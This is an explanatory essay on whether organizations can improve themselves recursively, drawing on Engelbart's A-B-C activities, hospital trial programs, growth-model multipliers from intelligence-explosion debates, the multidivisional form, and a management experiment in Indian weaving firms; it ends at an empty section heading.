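# Whether organizations can improve themselves recursively

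## What would it mean for an organization to improve itself recursively?

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that makes the improver better at making further improvements. The phrase comes from writing about artificial intelligence, but people were attempting it long before computers. Armies run staff colleges, firms hire consultants and reorganize their divisions, and laboratories build instruments and use them to build better ones. Some of this effort goes into becoming better at improving. No organization has pulled so far ahead that nobody can compete with it, even though one might expect this of an organization that started early and kept at it.

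*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly listed companies in North America from 1950 to 2009 and found that they had a half-life of about a decade, regardless of industry. A company's yearly risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. This is weak evidence against recursive improvement. If companies generally got better at improving themselves, a forty-year-old company should be much safer than a five-year-old one, but disappearing is not the same as failing. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, compared with 8% for bankruptcy and liquidation together, and a buyer may want a company because it is good. The risk would also stay flat if all companies were improving faster and faster but at the same pace as their rivals.

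In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson framed recursive improvement as a business plan, at the start of a blog debate reprinted in full in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. His imaginary company, UberTool, makes tools that are useful for making tools. It keeps the improvements to itself, builds each generation of tools with the last, and enters the market only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that tools do improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually end quickly because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which tend to come from a large community of builders and users. The nearest real case he knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. The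 laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

### People and their tools

An organization is a group of people working toward shared ends, together with their routines, tools and computers. Engelbart (1992) argued in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* that everything an organization can do depends on both a Human System of skills, customs, procedures and training, and a Tool System of media, machines and computers. Neither is worth much alone. When a hospital ward's records system goes down, care gets worse even though the staff is the same. A bulldozer moves more earth than a shovel, but only if its driver is trained.

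There is a second reason to count the computers as part of an organization. If an organization were only its members, its intelligence would not grow, because their brains do not. The LessWrong essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* includes a version of this objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, who pointed out that skulls limit the brains inside an organization while an AI could fill a warehouse. The essay replies that many organizations own or rent such warehouses too. That seems right, but it means that a firm can become more capable by buying a faster computer, without anyone there having learned anything, and such a purchase counts only weakly as self-improvement.

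### Engelbart's three activities

Engelbart sorted what organizations do into three activities. A is the daily work, B is improving how A gets done, and C is improving how B gets done.

In an invented hospital, the emergency department sees 200 patients a day, who wait an hour on average for a doctor. Treating them is A. One year the managers do B by stationing a nurse at the door to order blood tests as soon as each patient arrives, and the average wait falls to 50 minutes.

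The hospital picked the nurse at the door through a yearly procedure. Senior staff choose ten ideas they like, introduce all ten everywhere, and compare this year's waits with last year's. Suppose two of the ten work. Nobody can tell which two, so the hospital keeps all ten, and the other eight go on taking up staff time. Then somebody proposes running each idea on alternate weeks for six weeks, comparing the weeks, and dropping whatever makes no difference. With the time this frees, the staff can try twenty ideas a year and keep four. This new procedure is C. It doesn't shorten waits by itself, but from then on they fall about twice as fast.

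NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has done something close to this. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes a year in which staff telephoned about 19,000 discharged patients to keep them from being readmitted, mailed thousands of reminder letters and showed doctors millions of on-screen prompts. Such programs cost more than a million dollars a year, and until recently nobody knew whether they worked. In January 2018 a small team began giving programs to some patients or clinics and not others, more or less at random, and comparing the results. It finished ten of these tests in the first year for less than $350,000. The telephone calls had made no difference to readmissions, and the letters had no effect either.

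The team also learned how to run better trials from running them. Its first trial compared two versions of a prompt reminding nurses to give flu vaccinations, assigning the versions by patient. Since each nurse looked after many patients, nearly every nurse saw both versions, and the comparison was worthless. The next trial of a prompt assigned versions by clinic. The first trial was still useful because it drew attention to prompts appearing in operating rooms. After further fixes, the number of flu prompts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day with no loss of vaccination orders (Xie, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*).

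When the trials are used to correct their own method, C is improving C, which makes the improvement recursive. Otherwise someone would have to invent a D to improve C, then an E to improve D, each with its own staff. Engelbart proposed instead that whatever C produces should serve C as well as B. He looked for abilities that all three activities share, such as spotting a need, putting a solution in place and absorbing the lessons, because improving one of these would help all three at once. He called this approach bootstrapping. In a later talk, *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2002) gave the example of the hyperlinks that his own researchers built, decades before the web, and relied on to keep track of their work.

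C activity, which improves how an organization improves, is rare. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement* describes it as "barely a blip on the radar" in most organizations, and describes most B activity, which improves the organization's core work, as ad hoc, done once and then dropped. C may be rare partly because it looks wasteful. It consists largely of trying several routes to the same goal and comparing them, and Engelbart remarked that no manager would install two rival accounting and inventory systems just to find out which was better.

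Having a C doesn't guarantee much either. Horwitz and colleagues reported that one wording of a smoking prompt, which told doctors they could bill for counselling, raised prescriptions of medication to help patients quit. Xie and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same series of tests over eight months, report no significant difference in how often clinicians acted on the prompts. The team had also hoped to reach dozens of trials a year. NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* reports 47 completed trials, on a page that lists publications as late as 2025. That is fewer than seven a year, compared with ten in the first year. The count is a crude measure, since later trials may be larger or better chosen, but it gives no sign that the testing itself sped up.

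### One-off, compounding and accelerating gains

An improvement can affect an organization's output in three different ways, which people often confuse. Suppose that output is 100 and that one year of improvement raises it to 110. Output may then stay at 110 permanently, grow by another 10% every year, or grow at a rate that itself rises each year, say from 10% to 12% to 14%.

| Year | One-off gain | Steady 10% a year | Rate rising by 2 points a year |
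|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 110 | 133 | 140 |
| 5 | 110 | 161 | 192 |
| 10 | 110 | 259 | 563 |

After one year the three are identical. After two, the steady grower and the accelerating one differ by about two points, a gap that ordinary variation between quarters would hide in a real firm. It is therefore very hard to tell from a few years of fast growth which kind of growth it is.

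Steady growth compounds without accelerating, though people often mistake it for acceleration because each year's gain is larger than the last. The firm growing at 10% adds 10 in its first year and nearly 24 in its tenth, but each gain is a tenth of what the firm already had. Its output doubles every seven years and a little more, for as long as the growth lasts. With the rising rate, the first doubling takes just over five years and the next takes between three and four.

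The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same distinction between exponential growth, which has a constant relative rate, and faster-than-exponential growth, whose relative rate must eventually exceed every fixed level. He also notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens as growth nears some limit. So even the steady 10% is a strong assumption over a long period.

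Engelbart's own account is looser on this point. He wrote that money put into A gives a "one-shot boost", money put into B raises the rate at which A improves, and money put into C raises the rate at which that rate can increase. In calculus terms, B acts on the first derivative of the improvement curve and C on the second. But yearly gains can rise while the percentage growth rate falls. Suppose a hospital's C activity adds a fixed amount to its yearly gain, so that output grows by 10, then 11, then 12, then 13. By the fiftieth year, growth has fallen to about 3%. In this simple picture, one permanent improvement in C does not maintain the percentage growth rate, let alone raise it. That requires the loop, in which the gains go back into the activities that produce them.

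Recursive self-improvement is therefore a claim about what causes the gains, which may speed up, slow down or stop. Ord, writing about AI, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where the gains soon fizzle out, and that usage suits organizations too. The flu-prompt trial was recursive because it made the next trial better, even if it led to no improvement after that. Runaway gains are the special case in which improvement accelerates because each round makes the next one larger or quicker. Whether that happens depends on how much further improvement each round sets off. A rising growth rate does not prove recursion, since a firm can also speed up because its market is booming or because it has begun buying its competitors.

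### Four means and four limits

The means of improvement are familiar. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how a group of minds can become more intelligent by adding members or organizing them better, which covers hiring and reorganization. Training makes existing members more capable, and research spending pays for methods and tools that nobody in the organization has yet. Any of these can serve any of Engelbart's activities. For example, a hospital adds to A when it hires a surgeon and to C when it hires a statistician for its trials. Most hiring, training and research budgets go to A and B, which is one reason to expect little recursion from them.

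The proposed limits would apply even to an organization that spent generously on C. It can select and teach people but cannot redesign their brains, so its members' minds stay much the same. Feedback is slow, and it may take months or years to learn whether a change worked. Each further unit of effort yields less than the one before, as Engelbart conceded about B in his 2002 talk. And organizations cannot copy themselves faithfully, so even the best hospital or factory has no reliable way to make a second site like itself.

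The question matters for AI because some forecasters expect a system that can rewrite its own code or training to improve at a runaway pace, and their argument seems at first to apply equally well to UberTool or a well-run hospital. Such an AI might escape whatever limits organizations if that limit is peculiar to people, but would face it too if it is something more general, such as diminishing returns.

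## When does self-improvement run away, and when does it level off?

Suppose a hospital finds a better way to test its own procedures, and its output rises by 10%. It puts some of the time and money this frees back into testing, which leads to further improvements. If each point of improvement sets off another 0.3 points in the next round (a multiplier, k, of 0.3), the first 10 points bring 3 more, those 3 bring 0.9, and so on. The additions shrink so fast that the total levels off at 14.3 points.

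If the first gain is g and the total gain is T, everything after the first gain repeats the whole series at k times its size, so T = g + kT, which gives T = g/(1 − k). With k at 0.9, the same 10 points grow to 100, and the hospital doubles its output. The formula holds only when k is below 1. At k = 1 every round adds another 10 points, and at k = 1.1 every round adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit. The table gives the gain in points over the starting level, counting the first 10 points as round one.

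| Multiplier k | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 200 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | 573 | no limit |

The multiplier matters most when it is close to 1. Raising k from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 2.4 points to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 100. An organization with a low multiplier therefore gains little from becoming slightly more recursive, which may be one more reason so few of them work on how they improve. The early rounds don't show clearly whether improvement will level off. After three rounds, the total gain is 27 points at k = 0.9, where the chain eventually dies out, and 33 points at k = 1.1, where it goes on forever.

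Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who argued against Hanson in their 2008 debate, used the example of an optimizing compiler to show how self-improvement can level off. An optimizing compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions and makes the resulting program run faster. The compiler is itself a program, so it can run on its own code. A second pass usually achieves nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slower one, only sooner. Yudkowsky then considered a more favorable case, in which the compiler runs out of time before it has searched through all the possible changes, so a faster compiler finds more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can then do 20% more searching. If the speedup is proportional to the searching, the next version is 24% faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8% faster, and the series levels off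 at 25%. Here k is 0.2, and 20/(1 − 0.2) is 25. Yudkowsky thought even this case was too generous, because it is unrealistic to assume that speedups keep pace with searching.

The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first human-made chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened, because k had increased but was still below 1. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches. The level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold.

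Nobody can experiment on an organization the way operators can on a reactor by pulling out a control rod, so estimates of k rest on arguments about returns. In one argument, which Yudkowsky describes without endorsing, each further gain in problem-solving takes an exponentially larger investment. If 1,000 units of work then yield a gain equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 units, reinvesting those 6.9 units raises the yield by only 0.007, so k is about one in a thousand.

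### Points and percentages

If the first gain is 10 points on an output of 100, a k of 1.1 means steady growth of 10% a round, which compounds without accelerating. If each gain is instead measured as a percentage of the current level, a k of 1 gives that steady 10% growth, while a k of 1.1 gives growth of 10%, then 11%, then 12.1%, so growth accelerates.

A multiplier therefore means little without a stated unit. Toby Ord gives a similar case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating for chess players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

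### Research effort and rising difficulty

Economists who study growth work in percentages. Their usual tool is the idea production function, a formula that links the growth of some capability to the effort that goes into researching it. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a team that never grows produces steady growth forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption and found that research productivity was falling nearly everywhere they looked. The fuller version of the formula allows for this:

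growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is capability, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ represents crowding and is usually at or below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β represents how much harder progress gets as capability rises. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate from a given effort by 2^β, which is 1.41 when β is 0.5 and 2 when β is 1.

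If research effort, S, stays constant, the organization keeps improving indefinitely, but every rise in A lowers the growth rate, since nothing else in the formula changes. With illustrative values of λ = 1, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 10% a year, capability quadruples in 20 years, by which time growth has fallen to 5%. After 40 years, capability is nine times its starting level and growth is 3.3%.

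*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that A^β grows in line with cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far, adjusted for crowding. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore doubles capability λ/β times. (If λ is below 1, this is exact only when effort grows at a steady rate.) The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In the example r is 2, so each doubling of cumulative research quadruples capability. Growth still slows despite these high returns, because a team of constant size takes longer and longer to double its cumulative research.

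If research effort grows at a steady rate n, the extra researchers raise the growth rate of A while the rising difficulty lowers it, and the two effects cancel when A grows at λn/β. An organization growing faster or slower than this moves toward that rate over time. In the example, a research staff that grows by 5% a year supports growth of 10% a year. For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and 4% annual growth in researchers to get productivity growth of 1.25% a year. Growth continues at this rate only while the number of researchers keeps growing at the same pace. A staff that grows by 5% a year is more than 130 times as large after a century, and no hospital or firm can count on expanding that much.

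The third possibility is that S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. The growth rate stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives this result for research done entirely by AI systems on a fixed stock of computers, where doubling the software's efficiency amounts to doubling the number of researchers. For an organization of people, S rising in proportion to A would mean that research effort doubled whenever the organization's capability doubled.

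### When only part of the gain comes back

Research effort rarely seems to rise in full proportion to an organization's capability. A hospital that learns to treat each patient in half the time may treat more patients, shorten its queues or cut its costs, and its trial team may be no larger or more capable than before. This partial feedback can be modeled as S = A^θ, where S is research effort, A is capability and θ is the feedback share. At θ = 1, doubling capability doubles research effort, at θ = 0.25 it raises research effort by 19%, and at θ = 0 it has no effect on research effort.

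The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λθ−β). The next table uses the same illustrative values as before, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, with growth that starts at 10% a year and compounds continuously.

| Feedback share θ | Growth rate after A doubles | Years to first doubling | Years to second | Years to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.71 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 0.25 | × 0.84 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
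| 0.5 | × 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | × 1.41 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

Growth accelerates only if θ is above 1/r, which is 0.5 here. The required share depends heavily on r. Epoch AI quotes an r of about 0.32 for the whole US economy, which would require θ to be above 3. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which put the threshold between 0.53 and 0.83.

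θ measures how strongly research effort rises with capability, not the share of the budget that goes to research. A firm that always spends 5% of its sales on research, and whose sales rise in proportion to its capability, has a θ of 1, provided that the money buys proportionally more research. Its research effort is small but doubles whenever its capability doubles. Raising the research budget from 5% to 10% of sales would make the firm improve faster by raising α, but would leave θ unchanged. A firm can therefore spend heavily on research and have almost no feedback, for example because it sets the research budget by tradition, or because competition forces it to pass every gain on to its customers as lower prices.

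*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% more capability brings a firm 0.7% more sales, that 1% more sales brings 0.8% more research money, and that 1% more money buys 0.6% more research, because good researchers become more expensive as the firm competes for them. Then θ is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34. None of the three links looks especially weak, but together they lose two thirds of the gain. If a firm has several loops, their strengths add up. For example, better products may raise sales while better software helps the researchers directly.

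### Single pushes and continued effort

Below the threshold, the two models seem to disagree. In the chain reaction, a hospital with a k of 0.3 gains 14.3 points and then stops improving. In the idea production function, an organization with no feedback keeps improving forever, though more slowly each year. They differ because the chain reaction consists of one improvement and its consequences, with no further effort, while in the idea production function researchers keep working whether or not their earlier results have made them better at it.

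One can put the two together by giving an organization both sources of effort, a research staff that grows at rate n for outside reasons and feedback from its own capability with share θ. Setting the growth rate constant in the formula gives

growth rate of A = (λn/β) / (1 − rθ)

The growth rate is again g/(1 − k), where g is the growth the organization would have without feedback and k is r times θ. This is because a permanent 1% rise in research effort eventually raises capability by r percent, which raises effort by a further rθ percent, and so on around the loop. In the example, a staff growing by 5% a year supports 10% growth without feedback. With θ = 0.25, k is 0.5 and growth is 20%. Feedback has doubled the growth rate, but k is still well below the threshold of 1, so growth fades if the organization stops hiring. With θ = 1, k is 2, and growth accelerates even if hiring stops.

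Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at the same kind of threshold for AI development. His reproduction number is the feedback from better capability divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. For the idea production function, it equals rθ. In his basic model, more money, computers or staff speed up progress without changing this number. An organization can therefore improve quickly while below the threshold, or so slowly that nobody notices while just above it. A chart of past growth isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so one needs separate estimates of how much feedback there is and how fast the work is getting harder.

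The multiplier can also change as capability grows. Burtsev considers a line of research with a limit. As capability nears the limit, difficulty rises without bound and the multiplier falls toward zero, so gains stop feeding on themselves. A new scientific approach may then move the limit and start the process again. The standard formula has no such limit because its difficulty rises smoothly forever. Ord points out that this comes from the formula's simple shape, and that more flexible equations easily produce a limit. So a prediction that growth will slow but never stop should not be taken as a finding about real organizations.

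Burtsev's model also covers organizations that learn from one another. Suppose each unit of improvement at one firm sets off 0.6 units at the same firm and 0.5 at a rival, which hires some of its engineers and reads its patents. Either firm's gains would die out alone, because its own multiplier is below 1. Across the pair, each unit sets off 1.1 more, so the gains grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar for sectors of the economy, where research in one field helps research in another and higher output funds more research in both. Growth becomes explosive in their analysis if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. This is a more precise version of Hanson's doubts about UberTool, the imaginary company that keeps its improvements to itself. If most of the feedback runs through other people's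 work, a firm that shares its improvements helps its rivals keep up, and one that hides them may lose the ideas that would have come back.

### Cycle time

The multiplier determines whether gains grow from one round to the next. How fast they grow also depends on the cycle time, which runs from making a change to knowing whether it worked and building on it.

Fermi's pile shows how much the length of each round matters. Its multiplier, k, was only 1.0006, so the neutron level needed about 1,150 rounds to double. This took two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products, which stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction would have been about 1,200 times as fast with the same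 multiplier, leaving no time to put the control rod back.

With a k of 1.1, the gain per round doubles after a little over seven rounds. That takes less than two months if a round takes a week, and 36 years if it takes five years. Burtsev finds that, for a given k, adding effort can't raise the rate of amplification above the natural logarithm of k divided by the cycle time. An organization with a k of 1.5 and a five-year cycle can reach at most about 8% a year, while one with a k of 1.1 and a one-year cycle can reach 9.5%. Organizations that make large, infrequent reforms may therefore lose to others whose reforms achieve much less but come every year.

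Cycle time also matters below the threshold. At a k of 0.9, a first gain of 10 points eventually grows to 100, but it takes ten rounds to reach 65. If each round takes five years, that is 50 years, and half of North America's listed companies disappear within about a decade. Most firms with this multiplier would be gone before they had gained most of the 100 points.

The idea production function has no cycle time, so any rise in capability raises the growth rate immediately, which can produce absurd results. In the last row of the table above, with θ = 1, capability reaches infinity after exactly 20 years. If the organization instead updates its growth rate only once a year, its capability after 20 years is about 53 times its starting level and grows by 73% in the following year. Ord proves that, however much each round adds, capability cannot reach infinity by any given date unless the rounds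 shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into the time available.

Ord illustrates this with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that the researchers who make computers faster are themselves programs running on those computers. Each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one, so if the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Ord doubts that any real process could keep this up, because making, testing and applying an improvement takes some minimum amount of time. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, improving by a fixed percentage each round produces ordinary exponential growth, though possibly at a very high rate. A hospital that reviews its procedures once a year, for example, can't shorten its rounds below twelve months unless it first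 improves its review process.

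## How much do reorganization and better management gain?

Reorganizing changes who decides, who reports to whom and which routines people follow. It can leave the staff, buildings and machines as they were, in which case any gain comes from using them differently. It looks like a promising source of self-improvement, since a firm that finds a better way to make decisions should also make better decisions about how to organize itself. For large firms, most of the evidence comes from one type of reorganization that nearly all of them went through.

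### The multidivisional form

In the early 1900s, most large American firms had separate departments for manufacturing, sales, finance and other functions, and the top executives made both the daily and the long-term decisions. Meeler (2002), in *The Effect of Organizational Structure and Diversification on Firm Performance*, describes how this structure failed as firms grew and bought other firms. The business historian Alfred Chandler traced the solution that DuPont and General Motors adopted in the 1920s. They split the firm into divisions, each of which handled its own purchasing, production and sales and answered for its own profit. Executives at headquarters kept the long-term planning, had a staff to audit the divisions, and could invest one division's profits in another with better prospects. Economists call this the multidivisional form, or M-form.

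This reorganization seems the most likely to make later improvements easier. It frees top managers' time, and separate profit figures let them see which division has found a better way of working.

Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, studied petroleum firms from 1955 to 1973. Up to 1968, while the M-form was still spreading through the industry, it raised a firm's return on equity by about two percentage points, or $2 more profit a year for every $100 of the owners' money. After that, when the firms had settled into their structures, the advantage disappeared. In 1981, Teece extended the comparison to eighteen manufacturing and two retail industries and found a 2.37-point advantage for the M-form.

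The reorganization may have kept working after the profit advantage disappeared. A firm that cuts its costs before its rivals do can keep the savings as profit, but once the rivals have cut theirs too, competition passes most of the savings on to customers. The whole oil industry may have stayed better run than before. The disappearance is harder to reconcile with recursive improvement, because the early adopters should then have used their lead to find the next improvement, and the one after that. If they did, their rivals caught up with those as well, since no profit advantage remained. The early adopters also had plenty of time, because the M-form spread slowly for a change supposedly worth two points a year. The sociologist Neil Fligstein found that the share of the largest American manufacturers using it rose from zero in 1919 to 84% in 1979.

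Even the two points are in doubt. Meeler counts four earlier studies that found a gain from the M-form, three with ambiguous results, including Armour and Teece's, and two that found no gain. Part of the trouble is that firms choose when to reorganize, and often do it when business is bad. Comparing reorganized firms with others may then understate the gain, because they were weaker to begin with, while comparing the same firms before and after may overstate it, because bad years tend to be followed by better ones anyway. Meeler wanted to correct for this but lacked the data for the 1960s and early 1970s.

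Canbäck, Samouel and Price, in *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, examined 784 large American manufacturers in 1998 and concluded that the M-form still went with better performance. However, in place of the M-form itself they used a hidden factor, estimated from one score for the quality of a firm's governance and another for how far it was organized in divisions. The factor accounts for about 74% of the variation in the governance scores but only 2% of the variation in the divisional ones. Their result therefore mostly links better performance to good governance rather than to the M-form.

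### The cost of reorganizing

The management scholar Robert Hoskisson compared firms' average return on assets in the ten years before they adopted the M-form with their average return afterward, allowing one year for the change. Returns rose in firms that owned unrelated businesses, did not change in firms whose businesses were related, and fell in vertically integrated firms, which own several stages of one production chain. An oil company that owns wells, refineries and filling stations is vertically integrated.

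Williams, Lamont and Hoffman, in *The Impact of Firm Strategy Type on Transition Time for M-Form Adoption*, checked the assumption that the change took one year by contacting the firms and reading their annual reports and press releases. Among 58 firms, it took 1.4 years on average in those with unrelated businesses, 1.55 years in those with related businesses and 2.24 years in the vertically integrated ones. Hoskisson had therefore counted part of the transition as part of the result. The firms that took longest also did worst, and Williams and colleagues cautiously suggest that faster may be better. It seems at least as likely that the slow change and the poor performance have the same cause. If one division refines the oil that another pumps and a third sells, the divisions are hard to separate and hard to judge by their own profits, so the M-form takes longer to adopt and brings less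 benefit.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a more general reason to expect losses in their 1984 theory of structural inertia. Customers, investors and employees prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Organizations achieve this by repeating their routines, which also makes them hard to change. When an organization changes its core, meaning its mission, lines of authority, basic technology or market, it loses some of that reliability. Its people have to learn new roles and rebuild trust, much as in a new organization, and new organizations often fail. On this theory, even a change for the better raises the risk of failure for a while, and an organization that keeps changing its core may fail before it benefits.

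Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this in 1993 on the history of Finnish newspapers. Newspapers that made such changes were more likely to close soon afterward, and the added risk faded with time. The theory fits less well with the first section's finding that a listed company's yearly risk of disappearing hardly depends on its age. That finding suggests that young listed companies face no extra risk that a reorganization could bring back. However, companies have usually survived their most dangerous years before they list their shares.

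The time a reorganization takes matters as much as its risk. If a firm needs about two years to carry one out, and another year or two to see whether profits have changed, it can complete perhaps three in a decade, too few for even a high multiplier to achieve much.

### Do 70% of change programs fail?

Consultants and academics often say that 70% of organizational change programs fail. If this were true, it would largely explain why reorganizations don't build on one another. In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Hughes examined five publications that give the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. About a decade later, he was still looking for evidence and had found none. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, the most quoted version comes from a 2000 *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael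 Beer and Nitin Nohria, who called it a "brutal fact" and gave no source. The Boston Consulting Group has published a similar estimate of two thirds, but it sells help with change programs.

Jones, Firth and Ogunseyin reviewed 200 case studies of organizational change and found that most of the changes counted as successes. But people are probably more willing to have their successes written up than their failures, so the true success rate is unknown. It is also unclear what should count as success, since a program can miss its targets and still leave the organization better off than it would otherwise have been. Testing for that requires a comparison with similar organizations that did not go through the program, which studies of reorganization rarely include.

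### An experiment in Indian weaving

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai that wove cotton cloth and had about 270 employees each. They listed 38 management practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording machine stoppages and checking how long yarn has been in stock. The plants used only about a quarter of these practices. For example, 93% of the plants that would later get the full program recorded quality defects, but only 29% looked at the records every day or by type of defect, and none had a system for acting on them.

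Consultants from a leading international firm spent a month in each of 20 plants, measured its performance and recommended changes. In 14 of the plants, which belonged to 11 randomly chosen firms, they stayed another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations. Those 14 plants raised the share of practices they used by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the plants that got only the advice.

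The firms that got the full program raised their output by 9.4% relative to the others, mostly because they spoiled less cloth and their looms broke down less. Their productivity, meaning output relative to all inputs, rose by 16.6%. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this raised annual profit per plant by about $325,000, roughly doubling it. The consultants gave the researchers a discount, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, puts the commercial price at around $250,000. A plant that paid full price would have earned it back in about nine months.

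With returns like that, one year's extra profit could have paid for another round of consulting, and the next year's for another. The firms did not do this on anything like that scale, and the list of practices limited what another round could have done. The consultants were helping the plants catch up with methods that factories elsewhere already used. The full program raised the share of listed practices that the plants used from 25% to 60%. If every practice added the same amount, adopting the remaining 40% would raise productivity by about another quarter. The gain would probably be smaller, because the managers had started with the practices that were easiest to adopt or seemed likely to bring results soonest.

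### What was left eight years later

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports what the firms had kept when the consultants returned in 2017. Plants that had the full program had gone from using 60% of the practices to 46%, losing 40% of their original improvement. Plants that got only the advice had fallen from 40% to 32%, losing two thirds of theirs. The gap between the two groups was still about 20 points, as in 2011.

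This was better than the researchers and consultants had expected. Before they went back, they predicted that the fully treated plants would be down to about 40%. Two of the researchers had once worked at a large consulting firm where the common belief was that such changes last about three years, which was clearly wrong in this case. But people who admire Toyota would have expected continued improvement. They think a factory that learns to measure and review its own work will keep finding things to improve, and that each new practice makes the next one easier to add. For example, a firm can plan its yarn stocks scientifically only after it has begun to record every delivery.

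The table shows the share of plants using a few of the practices. It counts all the treated firms' plants, including those where the consultants did not work.

| Practice | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording defects by type | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Analyzing machine stoppages at least every two weeks and planning fixes | 5% | 65% | 60% |
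| Monitoring defects every day | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Analyzing defects and planning fixes | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Displaying written procedures for weaving and its preparation | 10% | 45% | 0% |
| Average of all 38 | 27% | 58% | 47% |

The managers kept practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced inventory. Every plant that had begun recording defects by type kept doing so. The managers dropped most of the written procedures posted on the walls, which few plants had used before, and many of the practices that took up their time every day.

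For recursion, the practices that matter are those that help a plant improve further. Recording defects does not reduce them unless somebody studies the records and changes something, and seven of the 14 plants that had started to analyze their defects and plan fixes had stopped by 2017. Only three of the 15 plants that had started to analyze loom stoppages gave that up. One reason may be that everyone notices when a loom stops, while flaws in the cloth go unseen until somebody inspects it.

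In the plants that had the full program, the arrival of a new plant manager was the most common reason for dropping a practice and accounted for well over half of the losses. Across all the plants, firms also dropped practices when their directors had less time for the factory, often because of another business such as real estate or retail, and when they decided that a practice was not worth the trouble. New managers did not have the same effect in the plants that got only the advice. The study suggests that the fully treated plants had adopted many practices so recently that these had not yet become habits. It cites similar evidence from the United States, where the economist Roland Fryer traced the fading of an experimental improvement in schools mainly to the departure of principals. An organization can therefore lose some of what it has learned when one person leaves.

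The original experiment found that the treated firms opened more plants within three years, which might have been the start of a loop in which gains from better management fund growth. But the follow-up counted 20 plants in the treated firms in 2008, 23 in 2011 and 20 again in 2017, while the other firms went from 8 to 10. Some of the closures had little to do with management, since one owner died without a successor and two plants moved into other plants of the same firm. Still, nothing suggests that the treated firms were outgrowing the rest.

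### How large was the multiplier?

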